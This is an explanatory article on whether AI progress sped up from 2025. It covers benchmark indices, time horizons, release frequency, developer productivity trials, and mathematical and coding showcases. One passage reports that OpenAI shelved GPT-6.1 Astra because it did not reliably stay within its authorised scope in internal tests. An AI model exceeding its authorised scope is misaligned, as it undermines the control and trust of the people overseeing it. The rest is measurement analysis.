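# Did AI progress speed up from 2025, and how can a real change of pace be told from an impression?

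## What would count as an acceleration?

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which new AI models improve on earlier ones. Researchers measure it mostly on frontier models, the most capable at a given date, and mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. During 2025 and 2026, many people who built, tested or wrote about AI came to believe that the pace had risen sharply. Others thought that it had not changed, or that progress was stalling.

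The evidence points to three possible dates for a change. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds one in April 2024, when the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model estimated from many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evidence for October 2025 comes from a single company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, the nonprofit that devised the time horizon, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed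 up its own development?* quotes the main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have gained since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's own version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The 90% figure for April 2024 and the 1.9 times figure for October 2025 aren't directly comparable, although they look the same. They cover different models and comparison periods, and Anthropic uses its own index.

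Both dates in 2024 fall near a change in how companies train their models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), in which they score a model's attempts at a task and strengthen the behaviour that succeeded. April 2024 is five months before those releases, which is a reason to treat a date estimated from a fitted curve as approximate.

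A single benchmark cannot show whether AI progress has sped up over the long term. As models improve, the benchmark reaches saturation, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Researchers then write a harder one, but nobody can join the old and new scores into a long trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Scores on a single benchmark also flatten near the top, whether or not the models have stopped improving, because a model that has gone from 40% to 80% cannot gain another 40 points.

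The ECI and the time horizon are meant to put models from several years on one scale, though the time horizon also has a ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR could not set a firm upper limit on the model's ability. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

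### Steady growth, jumps, breaks and curves

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so charts of them usually have a logarithmic vertical axis. On such an axis, multiplying by the same factor always covers the same distance, so the step from one hour to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to twenty. Steady exponential growth, or growth by the same factor in every equal period, therefore appears as a straight line.

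A straight line of this kind can be very steep. METR's original paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a one-hour horizon becomes about 380 hours in five years, which is more than two months of full-time work. The paper's much-discussed extrapolation, that within five years AI systems could automate many software tasks that take people a month, therefore assumes no acceleration. People might still call such growth "accelerating" in everyday speech, since the number of minutes added each year keeps rising. But the pace on a logarithmic chart is the slope of the line, which increases only if the doubling time gets shorter.

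A trend line can change in several ways. In a one-off jump, it moves up to a new level and then resumes its old slope. In a trend break, the slope changes at some date and stays changed. In continuous curvature, the slope steepens a little all the time, so the change has no single date. Suppose the horizon starts at 60 minutes and first doubles in seven months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After a year, the horizon would be only about ten minutes longer than if it had kept doubling every seven months, too little to notice. But the doubling times add up to 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. The formula must fail before then, but a curve that looks almost straight at first can still lead to a very different forecast.

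Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to the historical data, including a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A jump in level and a break in slope can also occur together. On three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, the best description had reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast as other models.

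### A worked example

If the frontier time horizon starts at 60 minutes and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 60 × 2^(*t*/*d*) minutes after *t* months. The table compares steady doubling every seven months with two alternatives, a trend break that shortens the doubling time to 3.5 months and a one-off fourfold jump that leaves the doubling time at seven months.

| Months after the change | No change (minutes) | Trend break (minutes) | One-off jump (minutes) |
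|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| 12 | 197 | 646 | 788 |
| 14 | 240 | 960 | 960 |
| 24 | 646 | 6,956 | 2,584 |

Someone comparing the best model at the start with the best model a year later can see that something has happened, since both 646 and 788 are far above 197, but can't tell what. The jump even gives a slightly higher figure, and details of measurement can produce a difference as large as the one between the two figures. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, cites a recalculation that credits Claude Opus 4.6 with success on all the short tasks it had failed. Oddly, this lowers the model's estimated horizon by about 25%, more than the gap between 788 and 646.

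Readings from the first few months would help, because a jump has its full effect at once, while the effect of faster doubling builds over time. But frontier models come out at intervals, so one high early reading may reflect a single unusually good model. The second year settles the question, because between month 12 and month 24 the horizon grows almost elevenfold after the trend break and a little over threefold after the jump.

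The same question arose with Anthropic's models in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He says the company's newer, unreleased models rule this out. If the measurements of those models are sound, the later data points would distinguish a single step from a faster pace, as the second year does in the table.

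The pace before the supposed change matters just as much, because an ordinary pace looks fast after a slow period. Epoch AI puts the pace on the ECI at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward, but cautions that the estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic, warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

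### Faster on which scale?

All of these comparisons depend on equal steps along the vertical axis representing equal changes. Lewis argues that no such axis exists for general capability. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, so Celsius is an interval scale and a rate of warming has a definite meaning. The Kelvin scale also has a true zero, so it supports ratios, and 200 kelvin is twice as hot as 100. Scores on a test of ability usually support only weaker comparisons. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better.

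The more elaborate measures have the same problem. An Elo rating, as used in chess, turns wins and losses into a number, and equal gaps in rating mean equal odds of winning. But those gaps need not reflect equal differences in skill at anything else. A model that beats another on a coding test 999 times in 1,000 is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. The ECI's statistical model uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores into ability. In the simplest case, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Those sizes depend on the assumed curve, and other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis concedes that the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. He worries more that the benchmarks change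 along with the models.

Time horizons are measured in units of fixed length with a true zero, but equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, one of 719. If ability grew in proportion to minutes, that one update would be a larger advance than all of computing history up to Opus 4.5. He thinks it more likely that ability grows in proportion to the number of doublings, partly because the time people need for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. On that reading, the same exponential growth in time horizons represents steady, roughly linear improvement in ability, much like the line on an ECI chart.

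"Twice as fast" therefore always means twice as fast on a stated scale, even when progress is counted in years. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before. The comparison treats a stretch near the top of the index as equal to one lower down, and Lewis doubts that they are equal.

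His argument does not extend to sharp breaks, which an arbitrary unit is not enough to explain. If the line on a chart steepens abruptly at one date, any smooth stretching of the vertical axis that keeps the models in order will leave a corner there, with the same ratio between the slopes immediately before and after it, because it stretches both sides equally at that point. Only a sudden change of scale at the level models had reached by then could create or remove the corner. In practice, though, analysts have only a handful of frontier models a year and must compare slopes over long periods, during which a smooth distortion can also distort the comparison.

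Agreement between scales that researchers built in different ways is therefore stronger evidence of an acceleration than a change in one scale alone. The ECI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, while the time horizon is based on how long people spend on tasks. If a flaw in one of them had produced its 2024 acceleration, there would be no obvious reason for the other to speed up that year.

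Lewis proposes a reason. METR's collection combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and he finds that the upward kink in models' scores falls close to where the two sets meet. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply, because a small gain in reliability at each step adds up over many steps. If so, steady improvement would appear to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. On the ECI, the kink coincides with the introduction of many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. He calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The two scales might therefore share a bias, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence of an acceleration.

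Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply while the statistical model corrects for this properly, in which case the acceleration stands. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, doesn't settle which explanation is right. It is a set of machine-learning tasks that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis can point out that it is a single benchmark, so its results don't depend on joining older benchmarks to newer ones. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers have not aimed their RL at work under such constraints. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

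Epoch AI raises a separate concern that would apply even if every scale were sound. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where RL is easy to apply because a computer can check the answer. A real acceleration there might not extend to work that is harder to check.

Economic figures don't depend on test questions, and Lewis considers them the least bad of the available measures, but their slopes need the same care. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the revenue of frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, and gets a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the first part of 2026. Most of the increase in the growth rate comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year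 and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined rate climbs as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up.

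## Are new models coming out more often, and does that mean faster progress?

AI companies release models more often than they did in 2023, but how much more often depends on what counts as a release. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between the start of 2026 and 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks of that period. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the rate at about 20 releases a month from the major developers since November 2025, almost five times the monthly average in Amar Ujala's count.

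The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Epoch AI's list of models with ECI scores, which is a rough record. Models that anyone can download are left out, and updates under an unchanged name are counted only once. The figures for 2026 come from Amar Ujala.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| 2025 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
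| 2026, to 18 November | 14 | 12 | 11 | 37 |

The 2023 total is too low because Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores. Its data include no Google models for that year, although Google released PaLM 2 in May. OpenAI's totals for 2025 and 2026 are both 14, but they use different counting rules. Amar Ujala omits GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which appear in Epoch AI's data for 2026, and adding them brings OpenAI's 2026 total to 17. Removing the nano and Pro models from 2025 instead lowers that year's total to 10. Under either rule, OpenAI released 20% to 40% more models in 2026 than in 2025, a far smaller increase than the year before.

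Some releases share the same underlying model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight launches between 9 and 18 November, including new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two of the eight, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model with different safeguards.

### From a year at the top to seven weeks

The lead on the ECI has changed more often too. GPT-4 held it for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes through June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Leaders since GPT-4 have held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest any of them held it was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

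Some of the lead changes were between OpenAI's own models, with o1 replacing o1-mini, GPT-5 replacing o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro replacing GPT-5. Many of the margins are also tiny. Epoch AI ranks models by their estimated scores and counts any increase as a new lead, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores as new benchmarks are added. In its data to December 2025, GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but by mid-2026 the recalculated scores put GPT-5.2 ahead by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5 missed becoming an eighteenth leader by 0.3 points.

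Such changes happen easily when several companies' models are rated nearly the same. In March 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 Elo points of one another on a leaderboard where people choose between two models' answers. With a 25-point gap, voters are expected to prefer the higher-rated model only about 54% of the time.

More competing companies can produce more frequent new leaders without faster progress. Suppose one company releases a model each year that is 15 points better than its last. The frontier rises by 15 points a year, in a single step. If three equally good rivals join on the same annual cycle, with the four companies' launches spaced three months apart, the lead changes four times a year in steps of 3.75 points, and the frontier still rises by 15 points a year.

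Epoch AI's scores include a very similar real case. The table starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led in the summer of 2024, and splits the next 22 months at the release of GPT-5.

| Period | Rise in best score | New leaders | Average step | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 to 7 August 2025 | 20.0 | 6 | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| 7 August 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 11.3 | at least 6 | 1.9 | 15.9 |

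Up to GPT-5, a new model took the lead about every 69 days. Afterwards this happened about every 43 days, but the top score rose slightly more slowly. The later period ends on the day GPT-5.5 Pro was released with a large gain, which makes progress in that period look faster. If the period is extended to mid-June 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro still led, the rise slows to about 13 points a year, with a new leader every 52 days.

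The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* similarly describes the recent jumps as faster but smaller, and attributes the shorter leads partly to fiercer competition. It also notes that GPT-4 was an outlier when it appeared. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from it by less than a point, so the best score had hardly risen in almost a year. Comparing seven weeks with GPT-4's year in the lead makes the later period look faster than comparing it with a more typical lead would.

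The Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks, also rises in both large and small steps. Tunguz finds that it gains three to five points about once a quarter, with smaller gains in between. He counts 20 model releases a month, which works out to one large gain for about every 60 models.

A version number doesn't show how big an improvement a release is. On Epoch AI's scores, Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.9 points higher than 4.5, but 4.7 was only 0.8 points higher than 4.6. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4.5, and Google named its Gemini 4 models Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which don't indicate any order.

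### How quickly users switch

Developers adopt new models quickly. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs AI Gateway, a service that lets developers send requests to models from many companies. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that, in Vercel's November 2026 data, a typical model reached peak use within four weeks of launch and had a half-life of about six weeks. By September, models less than two weeks old accounted for almost 17% of use. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* adds that more than half of requests to language models went to models under two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. Within a month of a model's peak, three out of four teams that had used it had moved to another.

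These developers are not typical AI users. Clubic notes that the service's main attraction is easy switching between models, and Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that its heaviest workloads used more than 30 different models on average. Even there, Claude Haiku 4.5, by then a year old, was still among the most widely used paid models.

More importantly, people have reasons to switch models other than a large gain in ability. Fable 5.2 cost 20% less than Fable 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, produced text up to 30% faster. Tunguz finds that 84% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a similar service, goes through models behind the state of the art, many of them far cheaper.

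OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, compares use with ability more directly. Between 20 April and 22 November, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the average business user's weekly requests to its frontier models grew 3.5-fold, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. The researchers also checked whether demand had grown most where the models had improved most, across 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and marketing. They measured improvement by GPT-5.6's gains over GPT-5.5 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. The correlation between these gains and growth in demand was 0.34, so differences in the gains account for only about 12% of the differences in growth. Better models attract more use, but growth in use is a poor measure of how much the models have improved.

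### Lucky records

More releases also mean more chances for a model to score above its true ability by chance. Suppose that several models have exactly the same ability and that each measured score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is about the size implied by Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini (133 to 138). The best score among five such models will be on average about 1.7 points above their true level, and the best among 20 about 2.8 points above it. Quadrupling the number of releases therefore raises the record by about one point on average, even when the models are no better.

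At 15 points a year, one point is less than a month of progress, so this effect cannot explain a doubling of the pace. It also doesn't accumulate. If companies release 20 models every year, each year's record gets the same lift of 2.8 points, so the difference between one year and the next still reflects the true pace. A rise in the release rate therefore causes a small one-off jump in the measured frontier but doesn't change the trend. Luck affects changes of leader much more, because a third of a point can decide them.

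Frequent releases can also skew a trend line, because a period with many releases supplies more of the data points. For its April 2024 estimate, Epoch AI fitted its lines only to the 17 models that had set a new record. This excludes most releases but still gives more weight to periods when records came often.

### What public releases miss

Public releases can also make progress look slower than it is, because companies finish models well before they sell them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI dates its leading models by release. Using the announcement dates in its own data would cut o1's time in the lead from 98 days to 15, assuming o3 was as good in December as it was in April. The delay continued in 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 more than four months after the end of its training data, which TecAdmin puts at June 2026.

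A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it does not affect the measured pace, because it moves every point on the chart later by the same amount, but a changing delay does. If the delay shrinks from six months to three over a year, that year's releases cover 15 months of development, and the pace measured from release dates is 25% too high. If the delay grows from three months to six, the releases cover only nine months, and the measured pace is 25% too low.

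Some models never reach the public. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next Astra model to go on sale was GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A chart of public models omits GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI had it by September. Such gaps matter most at the recent end of a chart, where people look for an acceleration.

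### Eight months of progress in two?

People can read a lot into a single model, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and restricted access to it. Anthropic had scored both models on the AECI, its own version of the ECI that also includes its unreleased models. Earlier models lay close to a straight line that rose by almost 16 points a year. Judging by Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview was well above that line, with roughly 161 points compared with 153 for Opus 4.6.

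Anthropic calculated that if the line bends at Opus 4.6, the slope after the bend is 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the earlier slope. Commentators took this to mean that Anthropic had made eight months of progress in two. But Anthropic also tried placing the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and got a slope of 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the earlier one. The estimated speedup therefore depends heavily on where the bend is placed.

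The shorter the period, the more such a slope depends on when a model happens to be announced. A gain of eight points in 61 days works out at 48 points a year, which is well short of 67.4, perhaps because scores read off a graph are rough. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been 32 points a year, and if it had done so a month earlier, 94. An error of 1.5 points in each of the two scores also produces an error of about 13 points a year in the slope, nearly as much as the entire earlier pace.

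If the scores are sound, by April Anthropic had a model, Mythos Preview, that scored about five points above the old trend line. This is evidence of a higher level of capability, but either a one-off jump or a lasting change in the trend could have produced it, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and scored on the old line. That doesn't show that the jump was an illusion, because Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus.

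The models on general sale did not improve unusually fast in those months. On the public ECI, Anthropic's best score rose from 155.6 for Opus 4.6 in February to 161.0 for Claude Fable 5 in June, a pace of about 16 points a year. Only the models that Anthropic had not released could show whether progress had sped up.

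## Can people judge the pace from their own experience or from demonstrations?

People who use AI every day can be badly wrong about how much it helps them. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

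The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts' predictions were even further off. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But they misjudged how much AI changed the time a task took, which they could not observe because they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Screen recordings show that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. Some said that working with AI took less effort,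 which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

The slowdown result is now out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to people who had worked for an average of five years on projects with over a million lines of code, where an expert has the greatest advantage over a model. The misjudgement matters more for the question of pace. Someone who feels that AI is improving faster is comparing its usefulness on at least three dates. The errors would cancel out if people overestimated the benefit by the same amount each time, but there is no reason to expect that.

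### A second trial that developers wouldn't sit through

METR began another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

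METR does not trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If AI saves 60% of the time on three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 5% on the other seven, the true average saving is 21.5%, but the trial measures only 5% if the developer holds back those three.

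METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants worked on other things while an AI agent (a model that carries out many-step tasks by itself) was running, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much had changed. An outside re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates speed-ups of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers.

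Others drew firmer conclusions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains about posts claiming METR had found an 18% productivity boost. A blog post, *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), treats the trial's failure as a sign of how much the tools had improved. But a refusal to give up AI shows only that developers like working with it. In the first trial, many kept using Cursor even though AI was slowing them down.

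### Three times as fast, or 1.4 times as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

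The answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher can build an interactive dashboard much faster with AI than by hand, but might not have bothered to build it without AI. METR therefore thinks it is better to ask about value than about speed, and suspects that surveys about speed, including Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, produce inflated answers.

The respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The multiple rose 54% in the first year and was expected to rise 25% in the second. If these figures are taken at face value, the respondents had noticed rapid improvement and expected it to slow down. They reported a gain for March 2025, which falls within the months when METR's first trial found that AI slowed its participants down, although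 the people and the question were different.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected, but they may also do different work. If the trial did influence them, self-reported gains depend partly on what people have read. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical even of technical workers.

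### Why steady progress can feel like a leap, or like nothing

Even someone who judged each model's usefulness correctly could misjudge the pace, because usefulness does not rise evenly with ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's error rate per step halves every year. At error rates of 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the model completes the whole task 13%, 36%, 61% and 78% of the time. A user who will hand over the task only if it usually succeeds would find the model useless in the first two years and useful in the third, even though the error rate halved every year.

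Programmers were close to such a threshold in early 2025. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for projects in the trial. But the agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person still had to finish the work. A modest gain in ability might have been enough for a model to get these details right too. Since many programmers do similar work, thousands of them could cross the threshold within a few months of one another. They could then mistake a real and sudden increase in AI's usefulness to them for faster improvement in AI itself.

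By contrast, users whose tasks AI can already do notice little further progress. Since 2024, frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in subjects from history to law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that errors in about 6.5% of the questions leave no room for higher scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that is also broad, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. Someone who only asked MMLU-level questions would have noticed almost none of that improvement.

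People also often change their tools and habits along with the model. The respondents to METR's survey had used AI for programming for 19 months on average, but agents for only seven. The typical respondent therefore took up agents in the second half of 2025, between the two dates that METR asked them to compare. Participants in the second trial told METR that they chose different kinds of task once they had agents. The improvement they felt came from a better model, a new harness and new ways of working, and they could not separate the three. People switch from a chat window to an agent only once, so even a large benefit from the switch is a one-off jump.

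The circumstances of a model's launch can also hide progress. Lovely writes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, that GPT-5 had the best benchmark results when it came out in August 2025, but many people, perhaps unfairly, found it a step back in everyday use. OpenAI had promoted the model heavily, the launch suffered from technical faults, and the company cut off access to its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed.

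Attention also peaks at launch, before anyone has had time to check the first results. Lee thinks METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which appeared soon after the model's release, did much to create the impression that AI was speeding up. The estimate, about 12 hours, was twice the previous leader's, but its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the result to something like 8 or 20 hours.

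### Demonstrations and the missing denominator

A demonstration shows that a model has done something at least once, but readers can't work out its success rate without knowing how many attempts failed. The number of successes can also rise without any improvement in the models if people try more problems. If a model can solve 1% of a set of open problems, people will get about two solutions from trying it on 200 of them and about 20 from trying it on 2,000.

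Much of the excitement about AI in mathematics has come from problems that Paul Erdős posed in the twentieth century. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists 1,217 of them on a website, and 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about, and Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

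Bloom was far more impressed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its unreleased Astra model. But eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success and did not disclose how many. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the ten results. Knowing that the problem could be solved may have helped the people who tried it again. Still, some of the apparent gain in ability may simply have come from OpenAI being the first to try a model on these problems.

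Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test that counts failures. Bloom chose 68 unsolved conjectures that he considered both interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

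Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All 172 attempts on the other problems failed. A news story could truthfully report that GPT-6 Astra had solved a major open problem for $47, that it had solved five, or that it had failed on 97% of a fixed set. Including the failed attempts, the five solutions cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. The official score also depends on its spending limit. A model that needed 18% less computing might have solved problem 548 for under $300, raising the score from two to three.

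The official score can also make AI look weaker than it is. Writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean, because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The 3% is therefore a success rate under one set of rules, not an upper limit on what AI can do. Those rules are still useful for measuring the pace, because Epoch AI can give later models the same problems and budget.

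The conversion of Bun is a different kind of showcase. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this took 11 days and would have taken a small team of engineers a year. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, and the work cost roughly $165,000.

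The result is a working product, which makes it stronger evidence than a polished video. But the task suited AI unusually well. The old code specified exactly what the new code had to do, and Bun's existing tests, with a million checks, worked whichever language Bun was written in. The programmer Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor. Sumner also monitored the work for most of the 11 days. Nobody tested his estimate that a human team would have needed a year, and METR's first trial shows how unreliable such estimates can be. One success with one model also can't show how much better that model was than its predecessor.

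Public debate about the port was loudest before there was anything to judge. On 5 May, a day after Claude began writing the code in earnest, Sumner objected to "302 comments about code that does not work" and said that he would very probably throw it away (*Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, wesl.pages.dev). Four days later, the new version passed 99.8% of the tests (*Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, devtake). When Anthropic shipped it inside its Claude Code programming tool on 17 June, Sumner says, "barely anyone noticed". That is a good result for a port, which is meant to change nothing that users can see.

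### Experts who expected too little

People can also underestimate the pace. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, about the future of AI. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

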